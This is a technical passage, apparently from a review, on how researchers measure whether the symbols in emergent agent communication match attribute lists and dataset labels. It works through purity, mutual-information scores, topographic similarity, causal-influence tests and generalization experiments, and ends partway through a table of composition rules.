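The information bottleneck doesn't need a list of colour words, but it does need a similarity space, here CIELAB, which represents human colour vision. The agents in all the signaling-game experiments above also received colours as CIELAB coordinates, so human similarities were already part of their input. A network with a different kind of camera might group colours in a way that is efficient for its own sensors but inefficient when measured in CIELAB.

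The width of the bell curves is another assumption. Zaslavsky and colleagues chose a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart, and Chaabouni and colleagues adopted σ² = 64 for the networks in their colour study. The experimenter must also estimate how often speakers need to communicate each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived their estimate from the naming data of many languages, so human naming still affects the score even though no single language supplies the labels. As its title suggests, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) treats this need as a separate influence on colour words. Chaabouni and colleagues assumed that every colour was equally common, then tried an alternative and got similar results.

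For domains other than colour, researchers have to construct a new space of meanings. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the method to names for containers and animals. According to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), researchers have since extended it to pronouns and to grammatical markers of number and tense. In each case, choosing the space raises the same questions as choosing an attribute list.

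The measure also does not account for the agents' task. Tucker and colleagues illustrate this with a passenger who has two words to help an inattentive driver keep a car straight. The most useful system has one word for the narrow range of angles that keep the car on course and another for all other angles, whereas the most informative system divides the circle of possible angles in half. If the halves are left and right, the driver cannot learn from either word whether the car is going straight. A protocol that suits its task perfectly can therefore have low accuracy for its complexity.

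### A checklist for justifying a list

These considerations suggest four things to write down before calculating a score.

1. **The task's payoffs.** State which differences between situations affect the reward. If the receiver has to report attributes, they belong on the list. If it chooses between pictures, count how often each attribute distinguishes the target from the distractors, including attributes such as position and brightness that nobody meant to test. An attribute that the agents rarely need is a poor basis for criticizing their protocol.

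2. **The input format.** Describe what the sender receives and how its vision network learned to process images. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, trained some vision networks to treat objects of the same colour as similar, and others to do this for size or shape. These biases affected what the agents communicated. If the input already favours an attribute, a high score for it may reflect the input more than the game.

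3. **Human perception.** If the list is supposed to contain attributes that people find natural, give evidence that they are separable. For integral attributes, such as lightness and saturation, also report the score for rotated axes, or use a measure that depends only on distances. CIELAB is a reasonable choice for comparisons with human colour naming, but using it for agents with other sensors needs a separate argument.

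4. **The purpose of the score.** To predict what people will find easy to describe, use attributes that people learn easily, and confirm the result with human learners. A comparison with human languages should cover many languages, since a system unlike English may resemble another one. To find out whether a protocol has any regular structure, use a family of lists, as in the previous section.

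## Scoring protocols about photographs with dataset labels

In the small worlds of the earlier sections, the attribute list described every object completely. Nobody has such a list for photographs, so researchers usually score the messages against the dataset's labels, such as the name of the main object in each picture. Other people wrote these labels for other purposes. Two photographs labelled "dog" may differ in breed, pose, background and lighting, and the sender can use any of these differences. If a symbol depends on a difference that the labels do not record, rearranging the labels will not reveal that difference.

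Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues borrowed their 573 attributes for objects such as cats and sofas from *Models of Semantic Representation with Visual Attributes* (Silberer, Ferrari and Lapata, 2013). Silberer, Ferrari and Lapata wanted to predict which words people associate with each other. They started from properties that volunteers in a psychology study had listed for each word. Two of the researchers then looked at photographs and revised the lists, one kind of object at a time. They kept only visual properties, such as "is purple" for an eggplant but not "a vegetable". They also removed mistakes, such as scales, which eight volunteers had listed for catfish. The final lists had an average of 19 attributes per object, about 14.5 of which the volunteers had not listed for that object.

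These decisions were sensible for a study of word meaning. But the list marks every plum as having a pit, and most of the photographs show only the outside of the fruit. A sender that sees one of those photographs cannot report the pit, and would get a lower score on this list as a result.

### Purity in the photograph game

The best-known experiment with borrowed categories is Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni's 2016 photograph game. They used 100 photographs of each of 463 kinds of object. The same psychology study had sorted these kinds into 20 categories. In each round, both agents saw the same two photographs, which showed different kinds of object. The sender knew which one was the target and sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Both agents received the photographs as features from a vision network already trained to recognize objects.

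The researchers tried two designs for the sender, a generic network and an "informed" sender that compared the two photographs feature by feature. In a second version of the game, the agents saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object. If the target was a dog, for example, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The researchers meant this to stop the agents from relying on details of a particular picture.

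To score the symbols, the researchers assigned each kind of object the symbol the sender used most often for it, then calculated the purity of the resulting clusters against the 20 categories. The last column below is the highest purity a code with that many symbols could reach if all the categories were the same size.

| Game | Sender | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Ceiling for equal categories |
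|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | Informed | 58 | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Same photographs | Informed | 38 | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Same photographs | Informed | 10 | 100% | 32–35% | 50% |
| Same photographs | Generic | 2 | 99% | 19–21% | 10% |
| Different photographs | Informed | 43 | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Different photographs | Informed | 10 | 100% | 37% | 50% |
| Different photographs | Generic | 3 | 98% | 28% | 15% |
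| Different photographs | Generic | 2 | 92% | 23% | 10% |

The researchers saw the slightly higher purity in the second game as a sign that the agents were using more general properties, but the evidence for this is thin. For informed senders with the same image features and a vocabulary of 100, purity rose from 41% to 45%, but the purity of randomly assigned symbols rose more, so the margin over chance fell from 23 to 21 percentage points. With a vocabulary of 10, the margin rose from 17 to 19 points.

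### How the grain of the labels limits the score

The two-symbol codes have low purity mainly because they have only two symbols. Each symbol defines one cluster, and only the most common category in a cluster counts towards purity. With 20 categories of equal size, each cluster can contribute at most one twentieth of the objects, so a code with k symbols cannot score above k/20, which is 10% for two symbols.

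Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni noticed that their two-symbol codes roughly separated living from non-living things. Suppose a sender made this distinction perfectly, in a world with ten living and ten non-living categories of equal size. The purity of its messages would be 10%, although a person could learn the code in seconds. If we merged the 20 categories into "living" and "non-living" and rescored the same messages, purity would be 100%.

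The actual codes scored about 20%, so the real categories must differ in size. The ceiling for two symbols is the combined share of the two largest categories. One two-symbol code reached 23%, so these two categories must contain at least 23% of the objects. Purity can't be lower than the share of the largest category, because each cluster's most common category has at least as many objects in that cluster as the largest category overall does. One code scored 19%, so no category can hold more than 19% of the objects. The ceiling for two symbols therefore lies between 23% and about 38%, twice that maximum.

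The published chance levels for these codes are inconsistent. The reported margins imply that random two-symbol codes would score 4–6% in the first game and 16% in the second, although both games use the same objects and categories. A score of 4% is impossible, since purity with 20 categories is always at least 5%. For the generic senders in the first game, the margin column may list the chance level itself, 15%, instead of the margin. If so, the two-symbol codes beat chance by only about 5 points, which weakens the evidence that they separated living from non-living things.

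The informed senders reached only 41–46% purity, although their 38 to 58 symbols were enough to match all 20 categories. The number of symbols therefore does not explain their low purity.

A researcher can distinguish a coarse code from a mismatched one by reporting Ohmer, Duda and Bruni's two scores, consistency and effectiveness, separately. In the example with ten living and ten non-living categories, the sender always uses the same symbol for a given category, so consistency is 1. The symbol carries one bit, while identifying a category takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, so effectiveness is 1/4.32, or 0.23. A code that ignored the categories would score about 0 on both. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) would also be about 0.23 for the coarse code, but it wouldn't show that the code never splits a category.

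The games with coloured shapes show a related weakness in topographic similarity. In one version, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues made the colours and shapes equally common and showed the two agents the object in different places. The sender used five messages, which sorted the objects perfectly by colour. But the attribute list also contained shape, location and floor colour, and topographic similarity was only 0.06. Scoring each attribute separately would have shown that the messages were about colour.

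### Agents that can communicate about noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated the photograph game with the informed sender and examined the agents' internal representations of the pictures. They calculated how similar each pair of photographs was in the sender's representations, in the receiver's representations, and in the image features that both agents received. They then compared these three sets of similarities by rank correlation.

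After successful training on identical photographs, the sender's and receiver's similarities between photographs correlated at 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the input features was only 0.33. The agents' representations had become alike while moving away from input features that encode object categories quite well. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 for the sender. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 for the sender.

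Photographs of the same kind of object became less alike to the agents. They should have become more alike if the agents had simply learned to ignore differences within a category, as they might have because they never had to tell one dog from another. The game with different photographs produced a milder form of the same pattern, with correlations of 0.90 between the agents and about 0.4 with the input. Training succeeded in only 19 of 100 runs of that game, compared with 96 of 100 for identical photographs.

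Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image features with random numbers. Agents trained on identical photographs picked the right item 95% of the time, and agents trained on different photographs did so 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The second group did slightly better on noise than on new rounds of their own game (83%). Random numbers don't depict objects, so the code works without object categories.

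The researchers also presented 1,000 pairs of noise inputs twice, with a different input as the target each time. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. The researchers concluded that the sender compares the two inputs instead of describing the target.

This conclusion is probably right, but the swap test is weaker evidence than it seems. A sender that described only the target would also change its symbol whenever the two inputs had different descriptions. This would happen in 99% of random pairs with 100 equally common symbols, and in at most 98% with about 40 symbols, as in the original experiments. A result above 99% is therefore only slightly higher than a descriptive code could achieve. Keeping the target and replacing the distractor would be more informative, because a descriptive code would keep the same symbol while a comparative one would often change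 it.

### Why a comparison fits no list of object properties

Suppose photographs come in five equally common levels of brightness, and the two in a round always differ. The sender transmits A if the target is the brighter one and B if it is the darker one. The receiver always succeeds, and a person could learn this code in a minute. The table shows how often each kind of target gets A:

| Target's brightness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
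|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds with symbol A | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The symbol has an entropy of one bit. Knowing the target's brightness removes 0.48 bits of this uncertainty on average, and no other fact about the target helps. With many levels of brightness, the figure falls to 0.28 bits. A longer list of object properties cannot raise it, because the rest of the information depends on the distractor. But if we add one relation to the list, "brighter than the distractor", it accounts for the whole bit.

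The example also shows how a comparative code can score above chance on purity. The brightest objects always get A and the darkest always get B. If many bright objects are birds and many dark ones are tools, the symbols will partly match those categories. The purity results of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni are therefore compatible with the noise experiment, especially because their image features came from a network trained to recognize objects.

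In many later games the sender sees only the target, so it cannot compare the target with the distractors. It can still describe the target using details missing from the dataset labels.

### Teaching the sender some of the labels

The most direct way to make symbols follow labels is to train the sender on the labels. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had an informed sender alternate between playing the game and naming objects with 100 ordinary words. The sender used 88 symbols, and purity rose to 70%, compared with 33% for random assignment. When the target belonged to one of the 100 named kinds, the sender chose its exact name 47% of the time. The score mostly measures how much of the naming training carried over into the game, so we can't infer from it that agents would arrive at these categories by themselves.

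The human study from the first section used another sender, which had the same naming lessons but played the game with a different collection of pictures. Ten people judged each of 298 pairs. Given the sender's word, they picked the target 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The descriptions that people had earlier written for those pictures contained any of the 100 words in only 8% of the pairs, so the sender usually had no correct word available. All ten people picked the target when the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and eight of ten did when it used "fence" for a patch of land. A score based on dataset labels would count both words as errors.

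### Changing the game instead

Other researchers changed the game, hoping the agents' symbols would match the labels without training on them. When a score rises after such a change, the agents may be communicating differently, or the new test may use labels that better fit how they already communicated. We can tell which by comparing agents on the same pictures and labels.

Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, kept both fixed. Their sender described one small picture from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as cars and birds, and the receiver had to find it among 128. They worried that the agents would learn "hashing", giving each picture an arbitrary code based on its pixels, so they counted how many of the receiver's five best guesses belonged to the target's class. A receiver that understood only the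 class would score 5. Mihai and Hare put the score for pure hashing at about 1, but 1.4 is a better baseline, because with ten equally common classes the four wrong guesses would include an average of 0.4 matches by chance.

| Vision network | Extra demands on the agents | Success | Target's class in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on labelled photographs | None | 88% | 1.84 |
| Random and fixed | None | 95% | 1.66 |
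| Learned during the game | None | 89% | 1.53 |
| Already trained on labelled photographs | Sender's picture rotated | 83% | 2.07 |
| Learned during the game | Sender's picture rotated | 92% | 1.60 |
| Learned during the game | Rotated, with noise; sender also guesses the rotation | 69% | 2.05 |

Networks already trained on labelled photographs scored higher, but part of their agreement with the labels was present before the game began. The last row is more interesting because its agents never received any labels. Their extra task was to guess how far a picture had been turned, which is easier if one recognizes what is in it, and this moved them towards object classes. Since the labels had not changed, the higher score must reflect a change in the agents. However, the gain was small on a scale that runs to 5, success fell by 20 points compared with the plain game, and each row describes a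 single trained model.

In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021), Mu and Goodman had the sender communicate about sets of pictures. They argued that a game about a single picture rewards any strategy that identifies it, whereas people need words for whole categories, such as a word for lions that covers those they have not met yet. In their set games, the sender saw several examples of a concept together with distractors, and the receiver had to sort its pictures into examples and distractors. In one version both agents saw the same pictures, and in the other they saw different examples. The concepts were either combinations of shape and colour or species of bird. The bird pictures had labels for features such as beak shape.

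In their simplest comparison, agents trained in different ways play ordinary single-object games, so the pictures and labels are the same for all of them.

| Agents trained on | Shapes: accuracy | AMI | Topsim | Birds: accuracy | AMI | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 98% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 91% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Sets, same pictures | 91% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 85% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Sets, different pictures | 83% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

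Training on sets clearly changed how the agents communicated, and the change was much larger for shapes than for birds. Part of the difference in AMI comes from the variety of messages, since agents trained on single objects used many different messages for red triangles.

The labels also affected the scores. When bird agents trained on single objects moved from single-object games to set games, their topographic similarity rose from 0.04 to 0.15 without further training. The attribute list contained the individual bird's features in the single-object games and the species' features in the set games. For shapes, by contrast, the score of agents trained on sets with different pictures fell from 0.63 with a list of 30 pairs such as "red triangle" to 0.09 with a list of 312 logical formulas such as "blue or rectangle". Comparing a single-object game with a set game, each scored by its own list,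 would therefore mix the effect of the labels with the effect of training.

Mu and Goodman also tested whether the shape messages combine in a regular way. They trained a small network to take the messages for two concepts, such as "green" and "triangle", and produce a message for both together. For new combinations, receivers from the game with different examples sorted 70% of pictures correctly using these constructed messages, compared with 84% using the sender's own messages and 56% using the sender's message for the most similar concept. The messages therefore combined with some regularity, but not always in the way a person would expect. In one case, the sender's message for green triangles reused symbols from "green" but none from "triangle".

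### Symbols for birds on branches

The largest of these experiments, also from 2021, is Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni's *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, which trained agents on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 ImageNet categories, without a vision network pretrained on labels. The sender saw only the target and chose one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs. In some runs, the researchers randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the photographs, separately for each agent. They measured agreement with the category labels by normalized mutual information (nMI), which divides the mutual information by the average of the symbol and label entropies.

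| Pictures in training | Agents' vision networks | Success on photographs | Success on noise pictures | nMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Unaltered | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | Not above chance |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

Guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. Agents trained without alterations did better on photographs but could also communicate about pictures of random pixels. When the pictures were randomly cropped and recoloured, the agents could no longer communicate about random pixels, and their symbols agreed more with the labels. The test photographs and labels were the same, so this is again a real change in the agents. But by choosing these alterations, the researchers also excluded some attributes in advance, because exact position and colour became useless as a basis for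 communication.

Failure on noise does not prove that symbols stand for objects, as Dessì and colleagues point out. When they trained the informed sender from the earlier photograph game with 127 distractors instead of one, it stayed at chance on noise, even though the training pictures were unaltered. But it succeeded on only 31% of photographs, so a sender can pass the noise test and still communicate poorly. The noise also differed between the two studies. Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the image features with random numbers, whereas Dessì and colleagues used pictures of random pixels, which a vision network might turn into nearly identical features.

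The researchers looked at random photographs for the nine most common symbols. One symbol was used for birds on branches, another for dogs indoors, and others for objects that glow in the dark or artefacts with simple flat shapes. People easily understand these categories, but ImageNet has no labels for them. The agents also tended to divide the pictures more finely than the labels do, since each label had 50 test photographs and most symbols covered fewer. This finer division cannot explain much of the low agreement, because nMI would still be 0.95 if a sender split each of 1,000 labels evenly into two symbols and made no other change.

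The unofficial categories, such as birds on branches and glowing objects, were useful to the agents. The agents also succeeded on 72% of photographs from 80 categories that were absent from training, because the unofficial categories occur in those photographs too.

### When a label score is too high

nMI has no correction for chance, so a score of 0.58 can overstate how well the symbols agree with the labels. The test set had about 50,000 photographs and 1,000 equally common labels, and the sender used about 2,000 symbols. If we assigned the symbols at random, almost every photograph would have its own combination of label and symbol, so the joint entropy would be about log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. The labels have 10.0 bits of entropy and the symbols at most 11.0, so the mutual information would be about 10.0 + 11.0 − 15.6 = 5.4 bits. Dividing by the average entropy of 10.5 bits gives an nMI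 of about 0.5.

Dessì and colleagues used a permutation test, so we can trust that their score of 0.58 is above chance. But on a scale corrected for chance, such as adjusted mutual information (AMI), it would probably be below 0.2. The score of 0.50 for agents that could still communicate about noise is close to what random symbols would get. When there are many symbols and labels, researchers should report the average score of shuffled messages next to the real score, because a significance test does not show how large the difference is.

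Correlations between attributes can also inflate a score. Suppose 90 of 100 bird photographs contain a branch, and so do 10 of 100 photographs of other things. A sender with one symbol for "branch" and another for "no branch" has a purity of 90% against the labels "bird" and "not a bird", although its choice of symbol depends only on the branch. The 20 photographs that contain a bird or a branch but not both show this, because the symbol matches the presence or absence of a branch in all of them.

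Agents come to depend on attributes that occur together. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues tested agents trained on the 573 attributes. With messages of up to ten symbols, the agents picked the right one of five objects 98.5% of the time in training and 81.6% of the time for new real objects, but only 47.0% of the time for invented "chimeras" that broke the usual correlations, such as a mouse-like animal with wheels. A symbol that matches "has a tail" in the original data may equally well mean "has fur" or "is a mammal", and we can't tell which from that data.

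A score may also be high because the input already has the structure that the score measures. In the same study, untrained agents did no better than chance at the game, but they still tended to produce similar messages for similar objects, because a neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Some of the topographic similarity of 0.13 to 0.26 in the trained agents may therefore have come from the attribute lists they received. The score of an untrained sender with the same input is a better baseline here than 0.

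### The choice of test pictures

Even with fixed agents, the scores depend on the pictures we use to interpret them. Dessì and colleagues also scored each symbol by how close the labels of its pictures are in WordNet, a large hierarchy of word meanings. For agents with separate vision networks and altered training pictures, this score rose from 0.18 on the familiar categories to 0.32 on the new ones, while nMI fell from 0.58 to 0.53. The new set has only 80 categories, so two pictures with the same symbol are more likely to share a label, which probably explains part of the rise in the WordNet score.

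Researchers who interpret single networks have run into the same problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of individual neurons in a language model by reading the sentences that activated them most. A neuron could seem to represent one clear concept in one collection of sentences and a different concept in another, because each collection contained only part of what activated the neuron.

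*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that explain an image classifier through labelled concepts. These methods need a "probe dataset", a separate set of pictures with concept labels. The same classifier got different explanations with different probe datasets, and some concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. In a study with people, explanations with more than about 32 concepts were of little practical use, but existing methods often used hundreds.

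If a sender's symbol matches "bird" in one dataset, we should also test it on photographs of birds in unusual places and of the usual places without birds, because the symbol may track the background instead. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov's experiments (2026) avoid much of this problem by using pictures built from known attributes, but those pictures contain far fewer things to describe than ordinary photographs do.

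## Finding out why a score is low

A low meaning score can have causes other than the attribute list. The receiver may ignore the messages, for example, or the agents may have memorised a separate code for every object. The table below lists five possible causes in a sensible order for checking, since there is little point in looking for a composition rule in messages the receiver ignores. A single protocol may have several of these problems.

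| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver does not use the messages | Change the message and keep everything else the same | The receiver acts as before |
| The agents memorised a code for each object | Try combinations of values that were absent from training | The agents fail, even in a large world and with a new receiver |
| The code has synonyms or ambiguous symbols | Calculate consistency and effectiveness separately | One is clearly lower than the other |
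| The code has an unexpected composition rule | Fit a rule to some objects and predict the messages for the rest | The predictions are good although the score is low |
| The sender uses other attributes | Re-score under other lists, and compare inputs that have the same description | Another list scores high, or the messages differ reliably between such inputs |

### Messages that nobody uses

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two requirements for communication. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Another agent shows positive listening if those messages change its behaviour. Meaning scores measure only positive signaling, because we calculate them without looking at the receiver.

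In their experiment, two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages, and each chose an action. The payoffs changed at random every round. The researchers calculated the mutual information between each agent's message and its own next action, which was 0.20 in games with two actions. They then trained new agents the same way but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The mutual information was again 0.20, even though the agents could not communicate. It arose because each agent produced its message and its action from the same internal layers. When the researchers used separate networks for the two outputs, it fell to 0.03.

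To test for positive listening, Lowe and colleagues measure the causal influence of communication (CIC). They keep a situation fixed, try every possible message, and record how the receiver's probabilities for its actions change:

$$\text{CIC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a,m}p_t(a,m)\log\frac{p_t(a,m)}{p_t(a)\,p_t(m)}$$

Here T is the number of situations, a is the receiver's action and m is the message. The inner sum is the mutual information between message and action within one situation. We calculate this before averaging because pooling the rounds can hide the message's effect on the action. Suppose the sender reliably announces its plan, but the best response to that plan depends on the payoffs. Over many rounds, the receiver may choose each action equally often after each message, so the mutual information over the pooled rounds would be 0.

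In the payoff games, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The minimum for the published CIC values is the logarithm of the number of messages, not 0, so they need to be compared with that minimum. Blanking the messages is a poorer test, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages carried nothing useful. Shuffling real messages among situations avoids most of this problem.

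In a basic signaling game, the receiver's only information about the target is the message, so success above chance shows that it uses the messages. But it may not use every position in them. If two positions in a message encode the attributes perfectly and a third contains random symbols, posdis is only 0.67. To test whether the receiver uses a position, we can shuffle that position's symbols among the messages and check whether the receiver's accuracy falls.

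Chaabouni and colleagues did this with the two trained languages described earlier, which had posdis scores of 0.70 and 0.05. The table shows how often the original receivers then got each attribute right. With intact messages, the receivers got every attribute of the tested objects right.

| Change to the messages | Posdis 0.70: attribute 1 / attribute 2 | Posdis 0.05: attribute 1 / attribute 2 |
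|---|---|---|
| Shuffle position 1 | 89% / 69% | 31% / 18% |
| Shuffle position 2 | 100% / 3% | 30% / 25% |
| Shuffle position 3 | 1% / 100% | 15% / 20% |
| Shuffle positions 2 and 3 | 1% / 3% | 4% / 5% |
| Shuffle positions 1 and 3 | 1% / 68% | 4% / 4% |
| Shuffle positions 1 and 2 | 89% / 1% | 8% / 5% |

In the language that scored 0.05, shuffling any position makes the receiver less accurate on both attributes, so the receiver must combine all three symbols. Unused positions therefore do not explain the low score.

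### Memorised codes

If the agents have memorised a message for each object, the sender has no basis for choosing a message for a new one. Experimenters usually test for this by leaving some combinations of values out of training. The agents might train on blue triangles and red circles, for example, and then have to communicate about blue circles.

Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents on 90% of the combinations and tested them on the rest. One of their worlds had two attributes of 100 values each, which makes 10,000 objects. Among the languages in that world with over 98% accuracy, posdis ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis from 0.03 to 0.4, and topsim from 0.11 to 0.64. Agents with a memorised codebook would almost never guess right in such a large world, so even the languages with a posdis near 0 must have followed some rule.

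The researchers also checked whether the scores predicted accuracy on new combinations in 141 settings with different world sizes, message lengths and vocabularies. Accuracy correlated significantly (p < 0.01) with any of the three scores in only four settings, about as many as we would expect by chance in so many tests. But most settings had at most ten successful runs, so a correlation had to be nearly 0.8 to be significant, and the researchers would have missed many weaker relationships.

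A high posdis was more informative than a low one. Of the languages with a posdis above 0.5, 90% reached more than 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 50% of those with a bosdis above 0.5 and 11% of those with a topsim above 0.5.

Success on new combinations doesn't show which attributes the sender uses, because the same object is a new combination under many attribute lists. Suppose we leave colour 0 with shape 1 out of training in the 25-object world. Its colour, its shape, and their difference and sum each still appear in other training objects, so a sender could construct the right message whether it encodes colour and shape or their difference and sum.

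Agents may also fail because they have seen too few combinations to discover a rule, so failure does not prove memorisation either. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents scored 0% on new combinations in a world of only 100 objects, even when the researchers made the networks smaller. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of objects at 10,000 but drew them from larger worlds, so that each value occurred with a smaller share of the others. Accuracy on new objects fell from 92.7% with 100 values per attribute to 66.7% with 140 and 22.8% with 200.

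The receiver may also cause a low score. *Emergent Communication* (2022) points out that a receiver can overfit, adapting too closely to its training examples, and so make a language look less general than it is. The paper therefore trains a new receiver on the finished language, stops when accuracy on a separate set of objects no longer improves, and uses this receiver for the test.

### A harder test of generalization

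In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) argue that leaving random combinations out of training makes the test too easy, because the agents still see every value in many contexts. They used the same world of 10,000 objects but limited one value, 0, to three training examples: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The agents then had to communicate about the other 196 objects containing a 0.

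The original type of network scored 91% on ordinary new combinations but 0% on this harder test. A version with an attention mechanism, which lets the network focus on particular parts of its input, scored 98% and 42%. Its average posdis was 0.71, compared with 0.32 for the original type, and its topsim was 0.83, compared with 0.53. No language without a high posdis or topsim succeeded on the harder test, but some languages with high scores failed it. The researchers concluded that compositionality is necessary for good generalization but not sufficient.

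This evidence is weaker than it looks. The new and old networks differed in both their scores and their ability to generalize, and the network design could explain both differences. The researchers also calculated the scores on the difficult test objects, so garbled messages about those objects could lower both the score and the accuracy. Still, the harder test is useful for diagnosis. Agents that pass it can apply what they learned about a value from a few examples to many new contexts, which is difficult if they treat every combination separately.

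### Synonyms and ambiguous symbols

A language may have a simple structure but use several symbols for one value, or one symbol for several values. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that neither prevents a language from being compositional. Each synonym can still combine with the rest of a message, and context can make clear what an ambiguous symbol means.

Changing the colour-then-shape language for red and blue circles and squares has varying effects on the scores. In one version, every value has two synonyms, and the sender picks between them at random. In another, both colours have the same symbol. The AMI values assume a large sample.

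| Score | Original language | Two synonyms per value | One symbol for both colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posdis | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Residual entropy (low is good) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CBM | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| AMI | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Synonyms lower posdis because choosing between them at random adds to a symbol's entropy without adding information about the attribute. Posdis does not detect the ambiguity in this example because it excludes positions where the symbol never changes. AMI falls equally for synonyms and ambiguity, but consistency and effectiveness distinguish the two.

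*Information Structure in Mappings* instead measures variation within the message. Its synonymy score is high if many different symbols in the same position can express one value, and its homonymy score is high if one symbol in some position can express many different values. It also measures word-order freedom and entanglement. Entanglement is low if each attribute has its own position. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), which compares languages developed by people and by large language models, reports synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom alongside topsim because all three can lower topsim in a compositional language.

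These measures, however, depend on the attribute list. In the 25-object code based on differences and sums, each colour occurs with all five symbols in each position, and each symbol occurs with all five colours. When we describe the objects by colour and shape, the code therefore seems to have as many synonyms and ambiguous symbols as possible. But its consistency and effectiveness are both 1, because every object has exactly one message and no two objects share a message. It is best to calculate these two scores first, since they don't depend on how we divide a complete description into attributes.

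Variation in form may help explain why Chaabouni and colleagues found so little connection between their scores and generalization. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) describes a reanalysis in which Conklin and Smith found that compositional structure did help generalization once they accounted for this variation. Galke and Raviv attribute the original result to topsim. That can't be the whole explanation, because posdis and bosdis did not predict generalization either. Variation in form may still be part of it, since synonyms can lower those two scores as well.

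The language with a posdis of 0.70 shows how agents can cope with ambiguity. In the two positions that mostly encode one attribute each, the sender used only 96 and 98 different symbols for 100 values, so some symbols had to stand for more than one value. The first position was more informative about an attribute when the symbol in that attribute's main position was ambiguous. This is why shuffling the first position lowered accuracy to 89% and 69%, although neither attribute depended mainly on it.

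Apparent synonyms may also carry information that is missing from the attribute list. Suppose a sender has two symbols for "red". We can show it the same picture several times to see whether it chooses between them at random. If it always uses one symbol for bright red objects and the other for dark ones, they are not synonyms, and the list needs an attribute for brightness. We can then swap the two symbols in real messages to see whether the receiver treats them differently.

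### Agents that succeed with opposite meanings

A symbol can also seem ambiguous because the researcher combined messages from agents that use it differently. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, trained pairs of agents that took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green light, and the receiver had to open or close a switch. The agents shared only the signal and the reward, so the sender never saw what the receiver did.

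After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned the maximum reward, but on average the two agents agreed on the meaning of signals only 48% of the time. In about 40% of the 1,000 repetitions, the receiver always did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal. In another 40%, it never did. The table shows how two agents can succeed with opposite meanings if a red light requires a closed switch and a green light an open one:

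| | Sends for red | Sends for green | Closes the switch after | Opens the switch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | X | Y | Y | X |
| Agent 2 | Y | X | X | Y |

Each agent responds correctly to its partner, although it would misunderstand its own signals. Each would have a perfect code if we scored the two agents separately, but if we combined their messages, X would occur equally often with red and green, and the mutual information between signal and light would be 0. We should therefore score each sender separately before concluding that its symbols are ambiguous.

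This also shows that success does not prove shared meaning. A new partner can expose the difference because it hears one agent use X for red and the other use Y. When the researchers added a third agent, the average reward fell to 0.62 and recovered only to 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds. Groups of three agents that all interacted from the start reached a reward of 0.99 and agreed on the signals 98% of the time. A third agent did not help if two of the three never interacted, because the two sides could still use opposite codes.

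Many signaling games avoid this problem because one agent always sends and the other always receives. Success then shows that the receiver's responses fit the sender's messages, but not how a person should translate those messages.

### Unexpected composition rules

Researchers usually expect the parts of a message to combine as they do in "blue circle", which refers to things that are both blue and circles. Korbak and colleagues call this trivial compositionality. Other phrases combine in a regular but different way. The meaning of "good", for example, depends on the noun it modifies, so a "good cook" is someone who is good at cooking rather than someone who is both good and a cook.

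To see whether existing scores recognise less simple rules, the researchers wrote nine codes for objects with a colour and a shape:

| Code | How the sender builds a message |
|---|---|
| Trivially compositional | One symbol for the colour and one for the shape |
| Order-sensitive | The same symbol means a colour in first position and a shape in second |
| Negation | The sender has a word for "box" and calls a circle "not box" |
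| Context-sensitive | The sender gives the colour, the shape or both, depending on what the receiver needs |
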